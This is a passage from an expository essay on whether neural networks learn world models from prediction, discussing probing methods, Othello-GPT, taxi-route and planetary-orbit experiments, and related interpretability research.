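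These experiments are good evidence that training on prediction can lead a network to represent a hidden process, including parts that don't affect the next token. Shai and colleagues didn't test whether the network uses these representations to update its beliefs. The processes also had only three to five hidden states and two or three kinds of token. A full belief state for ordinary language would have more dimensions than the network's activations, so a model could hold only a compressed version. The theory doesn't yet specify what that version would keep.

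The result for an ideal text model concerns only the information the model must contain. Even an impossibly large lookup table would have to distinguish any two openings that lead to different continuations, so the result won't persuade someone who thinks a table understands nothing.

### Theories that produce the same writing

You can't learn everything about the laboratory from its log. Suppose the laboratory also has a lamp that someone switches on and off at random, and nobody records it. Including the lamp in a description of the laboratory raises the number of hidden states from two to four but doesn't change the probability of any log. Shai and colleagues note that infinitely many hidden processes can produce any given distribution of text. They expect networks to represent the smallest one, which would leave out the lamp.

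Choosing the smallest process doesn't remove every ambiguity. A second laboratory might keep the magnet still and have the assistant turn the source of the particles, so that they arrive with their spin at either 60 or 120 degrees to the magnet. Only the angle between the spin and the magnet affects the results, so the two logs have the same probabilities. An ideal model of the log would give 0.70 after one "up" in both laboratories, but nothing in the model could show whether the assistant had turned the magnet or the source.

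*Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* contains a general theorem about this limit. Text probabilities settle a relation such as entailment if and only if any two candidate meanings for the sentences of a language that disagree about the relation would give some text a different probability. This condition is necessary because if two such candidates gave every text the same probability, any method that used only probabilities would return the same answer for both, and the answer would be wrong for one of them.

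The paper takes it as uncontroversial that meaning affects what people write, and concludes that an ideal model contains every relation between the two. But the theorem gives no method for extracting these relations, and there may be none that a computer could carry out. The theorem also helps only with differences that show up somewhere in the writing. In the laboratory example, a single remark such as "I turned the magnet again" would rule out the moving source, if the model had learned from other texts what "magnet" and "source" mean. A larger and more varied body of writing therefore leaves fewer possibilities open.

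No amount of writing would settle some questions, such as whether many-worlds or pilot-wave theory is right, because the two predict the same experimental results. Physicists write differently about them, and an ideal text model would reproduce the arguments for each and how often people make them. But which theory is true doesn't affect those arguments unless it affects something physicists can observe. The model's probabilities therefore wouldn't show which theory is right, and neither do physicists' experiments. Since physicists share this limit, it isn't a reason to say that they understand quantum mechanics and the model doesn't.

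When two theories predict the same results for every reported experiment but different results for one that nobody has done, physicists can do that experiment. A model trained on existing text has only the reasons people have already given for expecting one result or the other. Its evidence is therefore more limited than a physicist's, but it still includes reports of experiments.

### How closely trained models match a known distribution

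All of this assumes that a model has exactly the right probabilities. Nobody knows the right probabilities for ordinary language, so nobody can measure how far a trained model is from them. Ranga, Bedampeta and colleagues avoided this problem in *Are Language Models Any Good at Density Modeling?* by inventing a language and choosing its probabilities themselves. Its sentences are the numbers from zero to two million written out in words, such as "one hundred and nine". They trained a small network with 6.3 million parameters on samples that were each a tenth of the size of the full list, then compared its probabilities with the ones they had chosen.

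They estimated the gap between the two using L(q) − L(p), the difference between a model's loss and the lowest possible loss, which is zero for a perfect match.

| How likely each number was | Gap before training | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|
| All numbers equally likely | 0.228 | 0.004 |
| Rising steadily with the number | 0.387 | 0.029 |
| A wave that repeats every 10 numbers | 0.427 | 0.007 |
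| A wave that repeats every 3 numbers | 0.688 | 0.732 |
| Bunched around one million | 82.1 | 24.9 |

The network learned the pattern that repeats every 10 numbers almost perfectly, but it didn't learn the one that repeats every 3. The first pattern depends only on a number's last digit, which the network can read from the last word. For example, the last digit is 2 if the last word is "two" or "twelve". The second depends on the remainder after division by 3, which no single word reveals. Ranga and colleagues' formula makes a number with remainder 1 about 14 times as likely as one with remainder 2, but the network gave all three remainders roughly the same probability.

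The large gap in the last row is less serious than it looks, because the measure is very sensitive to errors on numbers that almost never occur, and a plot shows the network matched the peak around one million well.

The failure on remainders shows that a trained network can fail to learn a simple rule that an ideal model would have to reflect, but not that the rule is too hard for networks in general. This network was tiny by current standards and was trained on only a sample of the numbers, and Ranga and colleagues didn't report whether a larger network or much longer training would have succeeded. The spin rule also has the advantage that the chance of "up" is almost the same at 74 and 75 degrees, so a network that has learned which angles are close together can estimate one answer from another. Remainders can't be estimated this way because they change completely from one number to the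 next.

Ranga and colleagues also found that, even where the overall match was good, the network gave "one" far too much probability, apparently because the word occurs inside so many longer numbers, such as "one hundred and nine". When all numbers were equally likely, this hardly affected the average gap of 0.004, since "one" is a single entry among two million. Spin exercises are also rare on the web, so a model's probabilities for their answers could be badly wrong with little effect on its average loss.

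## Probing models for representations of what their data describe

A network that correctly answers a spin problem may have halved the angle, or it may have estimated the answer from similar problems in its training text. The loss doesn't show which method the network uses, so researchers have to examine its activations. Most of them have studied networks trained on board games, because a board has a small state that they can write down exactly.

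### What counts as a world model

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, set out criteria that experimenters can check. They divide a network into an early stage, which turns the input into activations, and a late stage, which turns the activations into output. The network contains a world model if a simple function of the activations matches a simple description of the world that the input came from:

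g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w).

Here w is the state of the world, α is the process of observing it and writing it down, and f₁ is the early stage of the network. The function φ picks out the part of the world that interests the researchers, such as the direction of a particle's spin, and g is the function they apply to the activations to recover it. They must keep g simple, for example a weighted sum, because a complicated enough function could compute almost anything. In practice the two sides need only agree approximately.

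This definition covers the state of the world but not the rules by which it changes, so it requires less than what most people mean by a world model. But giving right answers is not enough to meet it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg would exclude a lookup table for tic-tac-toe, for example.

They add conditions to exclude trivial cases. A world model is "learned" only if no equally simple function could get the same information directly from the input. It is "emergent" only if no equally simple function could get it from the output. If researchers find the number 74 in the activations of a network that has just read "the magnet is at 74 degrees", the network has only kept something it was given. Finding 0.638 in the activations just before the network writes 0.638 is also unsurprising, because the network must have the answer before it can write it.

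The condition about the input also excludes quantities that are easy to calculate from the input. If a network reads the positions of a pendulum at regular intervals, a probe may find the pendulum's speed in the activations. But the average speed between two readings is the change in position divided by the time between them, so the input already contained it in a simple form.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call a world model "causal" if it affects the output in the way you would expect from its content. An example is the unit that tracked opinions in OpenAI's network for Amazon reviews. The network wrote negative reviews when the researchers fixed that unit at zero and positive ones when they fixed it at one. The unit didn't determine each character, so it was only a partial model of what produced the text. A world model can also be "local", meaning the network uses it for only some kinds of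 input. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suspect that this is the most anyone will find in a general language model, which might track a particle's spin in textbook exercises but not in forum posts.

### How a probe works and how it can mislead

To train a probe, researchers collect inputs for which they already know the property they want it to detect. They run the network on each input and record the activations at one layer, typically hundreds or thousands of numbers. Then they adjust the probe's weights, but not the network's, until the probe identifies the property correctly from the activations for most of these inputs. Finally, they test the probe on new inputs. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer and picks the answer with the largest sum. A nonlinear probe is a small neural network.

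A probe with limited capacity should do better the more its input reveals about the property it is trained to predict, according to The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* A probe with too much capacity may compute the property itself. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Melanie Mitchell imagines a network that reads the moves of a game and stores only a compressed list of them. A powerful nonlinear probe could learn to decode the list and work out the board position, and the researchers would wrongly conclude that the network had done so.

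The same danger arises with models of physical systems. The force on a planet changes direction as the planet moves, and a probe whose weights could change over time might calculate the force by itself. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) therefore requires a linear probe with the same weights at every time step.

Researchers can also measure how well a probe does without relying on what the network has learned. In a control task, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019, researchers give the inputs random labels and train the probe to predict them. If the probe does almost as well as it did with the real labels, it is probably memorising. Shai and colleagues did something similar when they shuffled the belief states among their inputs. Another check is to train the probe on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing.

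These checks don't show that the network uses what the probe has found. A thousand activations can be combined in so many weighted sums that one may track a property the later layers ignore. To test whether the network uses the property, researchers change the activations so that the probe reads a different value, let the network finish its calculation, and check whether the output fits the new value.

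### Othello-GPT

The best-known experiment with these methods, by Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) in *Emergent World Representations*, uses the board game Othello. Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's own discs. The player then turns the trapped discs over to her colour. A disc may change colour many times during a game, so a list of moves doesn't directly show the colour of the disc on each square.

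Li and colleagues generated 20 million Othello games of random legal moves and trained a small transformer, which they called Othello-GPT, to predict the next move. Each move was one of 60 tokens, such as "E3". They did not give the network the board or the rules, or tell it that E3 is next to E4. They trained another copy on about 140,000 human championship games.

Every legal move in the random games is about equally likely, so the network minimizes its loss by identifying which moves are legal. As with chess records, tracking the board at every token helps lower the loss.

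On new games, the top prediction of the network trained on random games was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the one trained on championship games and 93.29% for an untrained one. Li and colleagues also trained a network without any of the games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate on games it could not have seen was still 0.02%. This rules out memorised games as the explanation, but the network could have memorised rules about small parts of the board, since the same local arrangements occur after other openings.

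They then trained probes to report whether each square was black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time. The error rates below are for whichever layer gave the best result.

| Network | Linear probe error | Nonlinear probe error |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

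The nonlinear probe did hardly any better than the linear one on the untrained network, so it couldn't reconstruct the board by itself from whatever information about the moves random weights preserve. That is some evidence against Mitchell's worry, but training might also have made the move list easier to decode, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

The interventions are stronger evidence. Li and colleagues took 1,000 partial games, chose one square in each, and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe gave a different state for that square. They repeated the change in each later layer, because the network otherwise restored some of the original information. Changing a square makes some moves legal and others illegal, so they compared the network's top N predictions with the N legal moves on the altered board, counting illegal moves included and legal moves left out. The network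 averaged 0.12 errors per case, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone.

In another 1,000 cases, they created boards that no legal sequence of moves could produce. The altered network averaged 0.06 errors on these, compared with 2.59 without the change. A network that stored only a list of moves would have no list for such a board, yet the altered network predicted the right moves. The most natural explanation is that Othello-GPT represents the squares and uses that representation to choose its moves.

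### A simpler code for the board

Mitchell wasn't impressed at first, because the successful probes were nonlinear. She reconsidered after Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes work very well if they classify discs as "mine" or "yours" from the current player's point of view, instead of as black or white. These probes got up to 99.6% of the squares right.

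The difference arises because no weighted sum can recover a disc's colour from whether it is "mine" or "yours" and whose turn it is. A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's turn, and white in the other two cases. If these four combinations are placed at the corners of a square, black and white alternate, and no single straight line separates them. Linear probes for black and white got about 75% of the board squares right, roughly what you would get by knowing which squares were empty and guessing the colour of every disc.

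Nanda and colleagues also found a simpler intervention. They added a fixed list of numbers, the one the probe associates with "mine", "yours" or "empty", to the activations at each layer. Changing a disc's colour this way led to an average of 0.10 errors per case, about the same as the original method. When they "emptied" an occupied square, the average was 0.02, compared with 2.73 without the intervention. Mitchell and collaborators tried to disprove these results and failed.

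The history also shows that a failed probe is only weak evidence of a missing representation. Othello-GPT had an accurate, easily readable representation of the board, but researchers had first looked for it in terms the network didn't use. A probe for the angle between an electron's spin and the vertical might likewise fail on a network that represents the angle between the spin and the magnet.

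### One algorithm or many local rules

Reading the board accurately from the network doesn't show how the network works out the board from the moves, or the legal moves from the board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game onwards, Othello-GPT often had the correct set of legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggested that a simpler method may be enough late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. Changing the network's representation of the board still changed its predictions in these positions, so it seems to use more than one method at once.

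In mid-2024, researchers in a training programme with Nanda examined the calculation in more detail. Their interim report, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, describes many separate rules that each apply to a small part of the board. One rule is that if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 belong to the opponent. The rule is sometimes wrong, because B4 or C4 may already be the current player's, but later layers correct the mistake. Other units respond mainly to the number of moves played, which helps because nobody can play in a corner during the first few moves.

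The group also looked for units that detect the patterns that make a move legal. A move to an empty square is legal if an unbroken line of the opponent's discs runs from that square to one of the player's own discs. There are 1,036 such patterns on the board. In three of the later layers, units that each supported a single move detected 75.2% of them almost perfectly. The group couldn't rule out that the network also has one compact algorithm, but their best guess was that it has only the collection of rules.

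Mitchell compares this with Ptolemy's model of the planets, which added small circles to the orbits until the predictions fitted the observations. She argues that a coherent model of Othello should adapt to a ten-by-ten board, which rules about specific squares such as A4 and B4 won't do. She thinks people form more abstract models partly because they can't remember thousands of separate rules.

Some of the report's readers replied that a list of local rules may still be an algorithm. A program that checks for legal moves with a few lines of code also performs a long series of local checks when it runs. If a network does all the checks at the same time, an observer will find many units that each do one small job. The 1,036 patterns fit this description well. Each consists of a square, one of eight directions, and a number of the opponent's discs to trap. The list contains every such combination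 possible on the board (672 along rows and columns and 364 along diagonals), so one sentence can specify all of it. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, a later student study, describes its rules by the same three properties.

A transformer also can't easily update the board after each move, as a person does. When it processes a move, its early layers can't use the finished board from the previous move, because that board exists only in later layers. A game may have 60 moves and Othello-GPT has eight layers, so the model has to reconstruct the position by some shortcut.

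The readers' argument shows that a network with many local units could still have a general rule, but Othello-GPT may have learned each of the 1,036 patterns separately. If some patterns never occurred in the training games, only a network with the general rule would handle them. Neither the test without the C5 opening nor the interventions, which change the board but not the rules, were designed to check this.

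Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025), in *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, tested whether transformers could learn the rules of artificial worlds. In these worlds, each action requires certain facts to be true and makes other facts true or false. A robot, for instance, can pick up a box only if its hand is empty, and afterwards its hand is full. The researchers trained the transformers only on sequences of actions, without showing them the facts, and then extracted from them an explicit list of what each action requires and changes. Ordinary planning software could use the list to reach goals from starting points the transformers had never encountered.

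Transformers with standard attention, the mechanism that lets a token draw on earlier ones, failed on sequences much longer than those in training. A list of rules extracted from a transformer trained on shorter sequences still worked. So a network can contain enough information to recover a general rule without applying that rule reliably. These networks had more help than a base model gets, because their training data included sequences labelled as impossible, while people write mostly about what happened and rarely label what couldn't happen.

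### From board games to language

Othello-GPT has about 25 million parameters, a vocabulary of 60 moves and a perfectly regular world, and a language model could learn to predict text without tracking most of what the text describes. Andrew Ng, a pioneer of deep learning, therefore went further than the experiment does when he wrote in *Does AI Understand the World* that the Othello work was "a compelling demonstration that LLMs build world models".

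Yuan and Søgaard (2025) addressed part of this gap by training seven models, including the language models LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, on Othello. They concluded that all seven learned the layout of the board and that their board features were very similar. The original result was therefore not peculiar to one network. But the data were still Othello moves, so the study doesn't show what the same models represent when given a newspaper or a physics textbook.

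Research on ordinary language began with simple situations. In 2021 Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas tuned language models on English descriptions of actions in small artificial worlds. The models' activations contained information about the resulting state of the world, though it was far from perfect. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg accept this as evidence of a local world model but note that nobody had shown the same for text about other subjects.

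In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported that linear probes could recover geographical positions and dates from language models' activations. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg doubt whether this result meets their condition for a learned world model. People mention Paris and Lyon together more often than Paris and Lima, so a table of how often words occur near each other already contains a rough map. A probe might find in the network only what is already in such a table. To show that the network had learned more, researchers would have to compare it directly with the table, then change a city's position in the activations and see whether the model's statements about distances changed too.

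Later studies looked for features without choosing the property in advance. Anthropic's researchers identified millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Beckmann and Queloz describe a feature for eyes, found in 2025, that responds to the word for "eye" in several languages, to the colon in a typed smiling face, and to lines of computer code that draw an eye. These inputs have very little text in common, so counts of neighbouring words explain the feature poorly.

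Beckmann and Queloz also discuss a sceptical reply. Any system that predicts a complicated process well will have internal quantities that correlate with the causes of that process, but correlation alone doesn't make a quantity a representation. Philosophers have proposed that a representation must also help to cause the system's behaviour in a way that explains why the system succeeds. The bridge feature clearly affects behaviour, but making a model claim to be a bridge doesn't show that the feature helps the model succeed. The Othello interventions meet the proposal better, because the altered network's predictions were correct for the altered board.

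### Energy in a language model's activations

The most relevant experiment on physical quantities is by Song, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning*. They simulated three masses connected in a line by two springs and gave the language model Qwen3-14B the masses' successive positions as text. After seeing 32 to 512 time steps, the model had to predict the third mass's position for the next 32, while the researchers kept supplying the positions of the other two. Its predictions improved with more history.

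Song and colleagues then looked for activations that correlated with the system's energy, which was not given in the prompt. They found substantial correlations, strongest in the middle layers. The correlations grew with the length of the history and the size of the model, from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. The activations correlated much more weakly with random numbers of the same size as the energy.

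Energy is a better choice than speed, as in the pendulum example. Speed is approximately the difference between two positions, but kinetic energy depends on the square of the speed, so no weighted sum of the positions gives it. The correlations with kinetic energy, which changes from step to step, are more convincing than those with total energy, which stays constant throughout each simulation. Song and colleagues used 20 successful forecasts, so they had only 20 different values of total energy, and some of the model's thousands of activations might fit 20 values quite well by chance. The random numbers guard against this only if each simulation kept the same random number throughout.

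To find out whether the model used these activations, the researchers estimated how much each one contributed to the probability of the digits in the forecast. In successful forecasts, groups of activations in the middle layers that correlated more with energy also tended to contribute more. There was no such relationship in failed forecasts, or for the position of the mass, which the model could copy from the prompt. But in most of the failures the model repeated nearly the same number, so it isn't clear whether the contrast holds for other kinds of failure.

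This is stronger evidence than a correlation but weaker than an intervention. Song and colleagues explain that it is unclear how to intervene on a continuous quantity like energy in a model. If someone managed it, the result would be easy to check. A spring system's energy grows with the square of the width of its swings, so quadrupling the energy represented in the activations should make the forecast swings about twice as wide.

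### What a probe of the spin example would measure

No one seems to have looked for a quantum-mechanical quantity in a language model's activations. Sulc and Connor (2025), in *QCD in Language Models*, come closest. They tested open-weight models on quantum chromodynamics, the quantum theory of the force that holds quarks together, by comparing the probabilities the models assigned to different versions of a sentence. Most models assigned the highest probability to versions that gave the strength of the force as close to the measured value of 0.118. The models also correctly linked the force with particles called gluons. But the quark masses they rated most probable changed with the wording of the prompt.

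Sulc and Connor measure the models' output, though they call this probing. A model can prefer 0.118 because physicists often write it, so the method can't distinguish knowledge of the writing from knowledge of the physics. Comparing "3/4" with "1/4" after the 60-degree exercise would have the same weakness.

A probe of the standard exercise wouldn't help much, because the angle is in the question and the probability is in the answer. Researchers need a problem with an important quantity that appears in neither, such as the spin's direction between two measurements. Suppose a particle starts with its spin pointing at 0 degrees and comes out "down" at a magnet turned to 40 degrees. Its spin now points opposite to the magnet, at 220 degrees. If the next magnet is at 90 degrees, the angle between the spin and the magnet is 130 degrees. The chance of "up" is then cos²(65°), or about 0.179, and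 common mistakes lead to different answers.

| What the calculation uses | Chance of "up" |
|---|---|
| The current spin direction, 220° | 0.179 |
| The last magnet's angle, 40°, ignoring the result "down" | 0.821 |
| The original spin direction, 0° | 0.500 |
| The current direction, without halving the angle | 0.413 |

The researchers would record the activations just after the text gives the result "down" and before it mentions the next magnet, so that the network could not yet have begun to work out the answer. They would train a linear probe to read the current spin direction from the activations for many such problems, with different angles and wordings, and test it on angles left out of the training. For comparison, they would train the same kind of probe on an untrained network, on randomly assigned directions, and on the numbers and results in the text. The probe on the text should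 fail because the result "down" reverses the direction, and a weighted sum can't combine the angle and the result correctly. Linear probes had trouble reading the colours in Othello-GPT for the same reason.

If the probe passed these tests, the researchers could change the represented direction from 220 degrees to 160 degrees, a value that appears nowhere in the problem. A network that uses the direction should then change its answer from 0.179 to cos²(35°), or about 0.671. If the answer stayed the same, the probe would have found information that the network does not use.

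A separate intervention could test whether the network halves the angle for electrons but not for light. In a problem with a single magnet at 74 degrees, the researchers would replace whatever represents an electron in the network with whatever represents polarised light. The answer should fall from 0.638 to cos²(74°), or about 0.076, which is correct for light and a filter. There would be no reason to expect that change in a network that had only learned to connect 74 with 0.638.

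They would also need to run these tests on both a base model and a deployed system built from it, to distinguish what the network learned through text prediction from what post-training added.

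## Accurate prediction without the underlying law

Mitchell compared Othello-GPT's local rules to Ptolemy's model of the heavens, which predicted the Moon's position in the sky well. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, point out that Ptolemy's model also implied the Moon was twice as far from Earth at some times as at others. The Moon would then sometimes have looked twice as wide, which it never does. An astronomer who checked only the Moon's position wouldn't have noticed the mistake.

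A network could fail in a similar way. It might predict sequences like those in its training data almost perfectly and still give wrong answers to other questions about what produced them. Keyon Vafa of Harvard University and his colleagues looked for such failures in two studies, one of taxi routes and one of planetary orbits.

### Why legal moves are weak evidence

The taxi study, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024), starts with a theorem that helps the defenders of language models. It applies to any world with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, such as a board game. If a model allows exactly the legal next tokens after every possible sequence, then it allows all the sequences that are possible in that world and no others.

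Being nearly right guarantees much less. Their example is a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, in which the players keep dropping discs until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random contains no information about the board, yet it makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

Two positions in this game can allow the same moves for hundreds of turns before a difference shows. Vafa and colleagues therefore compare longer continuations. Their compression test takes two sequences that lead to the same state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. Their distinction test takes two sequences that lead to different states and checks whether the model finds the continuations legal after one but not the other.

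### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan, worked out routes between them on a map with 4,580 intersections, and wrote each route as a list of compass directions. They trained transformers to predict the next direction without showing them the map. One transformer learned from the shortest routes, a second from routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and a third from random walks through the streets. The largest had 1.5 billion parameters.

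Given new pairs of starting points and destinations, all three transformers produced valid routes at least 96% of the time, and the one trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time. The new tests, however, gave different results.

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Linear probe finds the intersection | Compression score | Legal differences found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | nearly 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
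| Shortest, with altered street lengths | nearly 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random wanderings | nearly 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

A probe could therefore read the taxi's location from a network that rarely treated two routes to that location alike.

The networks trained on shortest routes scored low partly because of their data. A legal turn that leads away from the destination never appears in a shortest route, so even a perfect predictor of those routes would rule it out, and the distinction test would count this as an error. Random wanderings include every kind of legal turn, so the test was fairer to the network trained on them. That network scored almost perfectly on the distinction test but failed the compression test half the time. The compression test is strict, because a pair of routes fails if even one continuation exceeds the minimum probability after one route but not after the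 other.

The researchers also tried to draw the street map that the generated routes implied. Their program added a new street only when a route couldn't be drawn using real ones. The map for the network trained on random wanderings had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. To rule out occasional slips as the cause, the researchers added errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network made them. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real map of Manhattan.

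Detours greatly reduced the share of valid routes from the network trained on shortest routes. At each turn, with some fixed probability, the researchers replaced the network's choice with another legal turn that left a way to reach the destination. The share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69% when that probability was 1%, and to 8% when it was 10%. The training routes averaged about 40 tokens, so a 1% chance at each turn puts a detour in roughly a third of rides. The network failed on about that share, which suggests that one detour usually made it fail. The network trained on random wanderings still gave valid routes 74% of the time when three-quarters of its turns were replaced.

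This network recovered from most detours, which suggests that it had learned something like a map, even though its routes didn't fit together into a single possible city.

Vafa and colleagues ran the same tests on language models with puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one seating. But when two different sets of clues allowed the same seatings, it accepted the same further clues only 21% of the time. The score is weak evidence about current systems, but researchers could repeat the test on any of them because it needs only text.

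### Planetary orbits

Johannes Kepler found in the early 1600s that each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from his laws of motion and a law of gravity,

F = G m₁m₂/r²,

where F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Kepler's ellipses predict where a planet will be, whereas Newton's laws also apply to tides and falling apples.

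Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network trained to predict orbits would get from the first kind of knowledge to the second. They simulated 10 million solar systems, encoded the planets' positions as tokens, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. Its predictions were very accurate. Even 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planets don't move.

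The researchers tested what the network had learned with a method they call an inductive-bias probe. It examines how the network learns something new, whereas other probes read the network's activations. Many rules fit any small set of examples, and a learner's inductive bias determines which one it adopts. A physicist who knows Newton's laws would favour rules that depend on masses, distances and speeds, so a network that has learned those laws should too.

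The method is easiest to follow in Othello, which the researchers also tested. Two different orders of the same moves can lead to the same board. The researchers give every board a random label, 0 or 1, and train the network further on 100 labelled games. They then compare the labels it gives to other games, and repeat this with 100 different sets of labels. If the network's bias follows the board, it should always give two games the same label when they reach the same board, but not always when they reach different ones.

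For orbits, the labels were numbers calculated from the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers compared the network with an "oracle", a simple learner that received those quantities directly. After the extra training, the network often made similar predictions for planets in very different states, and its predictions often varied between planets in similar states.

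They then tested the network on force, which follows from the masses and the distance. They gave it the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits of our solar system and trained it to predict the rest. The predicted forces had the wrong sizes and directions. In a larger test with thousands of simulated systems, a program searched for a formula that fitted the sizes of the predicted forces. It found a different formula for each of five samples.

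| Sample | Formula that fitted the network's predictions |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of these formulas don't depend on distance, and none includes both masses. The same program recovered Newton's law all five times from the oracle's predictions.

The network probably doesn't compute any of these formulas. A search program returns the best formula it can find even when the predictions follow no simple rule, and a constant like 8569.2 inside a sine suggests the program was fitting noise. The table is good evidence that the network's force predictions didn't follow Newton's law, but poor evidence about what the network did instead.

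### Language models that had read about Newton

The orbit network's training data didn't include a written statement of the law of gravity, but large language models are trained on text that states it many times. Vafa and colleagues therefore ran a small test on three of them: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun, with the size of the force at ten of those positions, and asked for the other 440 values. In the prompt, they called these values "outcomes" and didn't mention force.

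Someone who recognised the pattern would need only one known value to calculate the others. In the sample prompt, the planet's distance from its sun falls from about 27.0 to about 25.6 times the distance between Earth and the Sun. The outcome at the start is 2.91 × 10⁻⁵. By Newton's law, the outcome at the end should be larger by a factor of (27.0/25.6)², or about 1.11, which gives 3.23 × 10⁻⁵.

All three models made mostly poor predictions, and the formula search didn't recover Newton's law from any of them. So a model can have read the law, and probably be able to recite it, without applying it to numbers that nobody has identified as forces. But the test used only five solar systems. It also combined several tasks, since a model had to guess what the outcomes were and then write out 450 numbers without losing its place. A fairer comparison would include a prompt that calls the outcomes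 forces. If the models predicted well with that prompt, their difficulty would be recognising when the law applies.

### Was the orbit test fair?

The orbit experiment doesn't support a broad conclusion about whether today's AI models can understand the world, partly because the network was small by current standards and had only one kind of data. *Harvard and MIT Study*, an article in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, says a network that predicts orbits without encoding Newton's laws would be powerful evidence against the idea that they can. But representing force in a form it could use elsewhere wouldn't have helped this network predict its data. Text about physics, by contrast, covers bridges, tides and rockets as well as planets.

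The network in the main experiment also had almost no way to work out a planet's mass from its orbit, while the oracle received the mass directly. A planet ten times as heavy would follow almost the same orbit around a much heavier sun but feel ten times the force. The researchers partly dealt with this by including two known forces from each test orbit in the extra training. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose motions do reveal their masses. The network still failed, and the formula search gave m₁/exp(r). In the test on our own solar system, they rescaled the forces for each planet so that its mass didn't matter. The missing masses may explain some of the strange formulas but can't explain all the failures.

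Further training is also a questionable way to find out what a network has already learned, because it changes the weights. A hundred examples also may not be enough to connect useful information in the network to a new kind of answer. The paper's own Othello results give this objection some support. On the inductive-bias probe, a transformer pretrained on Othello moves did no better than one without pretraining. It was about as likely to treat identical boards alike, and less likely to tell different boards apart. But when the researchers trained both to report which player had more discs, the pretrained transformer was right 96% of the time and the other 75%. Learning to predict moves had taught the network something about the board that the probe did not detect.

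Vafa and colleagues can reply that networks that did better on the probe also tended to do better on such tasks, across five types of network. They also found a likely reason for the low scores. When they trained Othello networks to reconstruct the board, the result was often wrong but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real board. The networks seemed to keep the information needed to predict the next move and lose some of the rest.

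### Getting Kepler's law, then Newton's

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the orbit network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each a separate token. At the start of training, neighbouring intervals were as unrelated as any other two, so the network had to learn from the data which were close together. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had learned only a rough map, in which the token representations of points on a circular orbit formed four fuzzy clouds. A network that can't represent distances accurately will struggle to compute a force that depends on 1/r².

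Researchers trained new transformers on simulated orbits and gave them the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off into space. Adding random noise to the positions during training largely fixed this, and the new networks predicted orbits better than networks given coordinates as tokens.

These networks represented different things depending on how many earlier positions they could use. In networks that could use 100, linear probes recovered the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, but the force less well. The reverse was true in networks that could use only two. Liu and colleagues call the first kind of network Keplerian and the second Newtonian.

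Two positions are enough because of the form of Newton's laws. If a planet's last two positions are r₀ and r₁, and the time between them is a short interval Δt, the next position is approximately

r₂ ≈ 2r₁ − r₀ + aΔt²,

where a is the acceleration due to gravity. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last one bends it towards the sun. Suppose a planet moves in a circle of radius 1, in units where a is also 1, and Δt is 0.2. Continuing in a straight line misses the next position by about 0.04, but adding the acceleration reduces the error to about 0.0001. A network that can use only two positions therefore has to compute something very close to the force to predict well.

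This also makes the discovery of the force less surprising. Rearranging the formula gives the acceleration as a weighted sum of the two inputs and the output, so it may hardly count as an emergent world model by the criteria of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they already knew that Newton's laws require no more, and they kept the sun's mass fixed, so their networks could not learn how force depends on mass. They didn't repeat the inductive-bias probe, so nobody knows whether their Newtonian network would have passed it. They acknowledge that a probe can find a law only if researchers already know what to look for.

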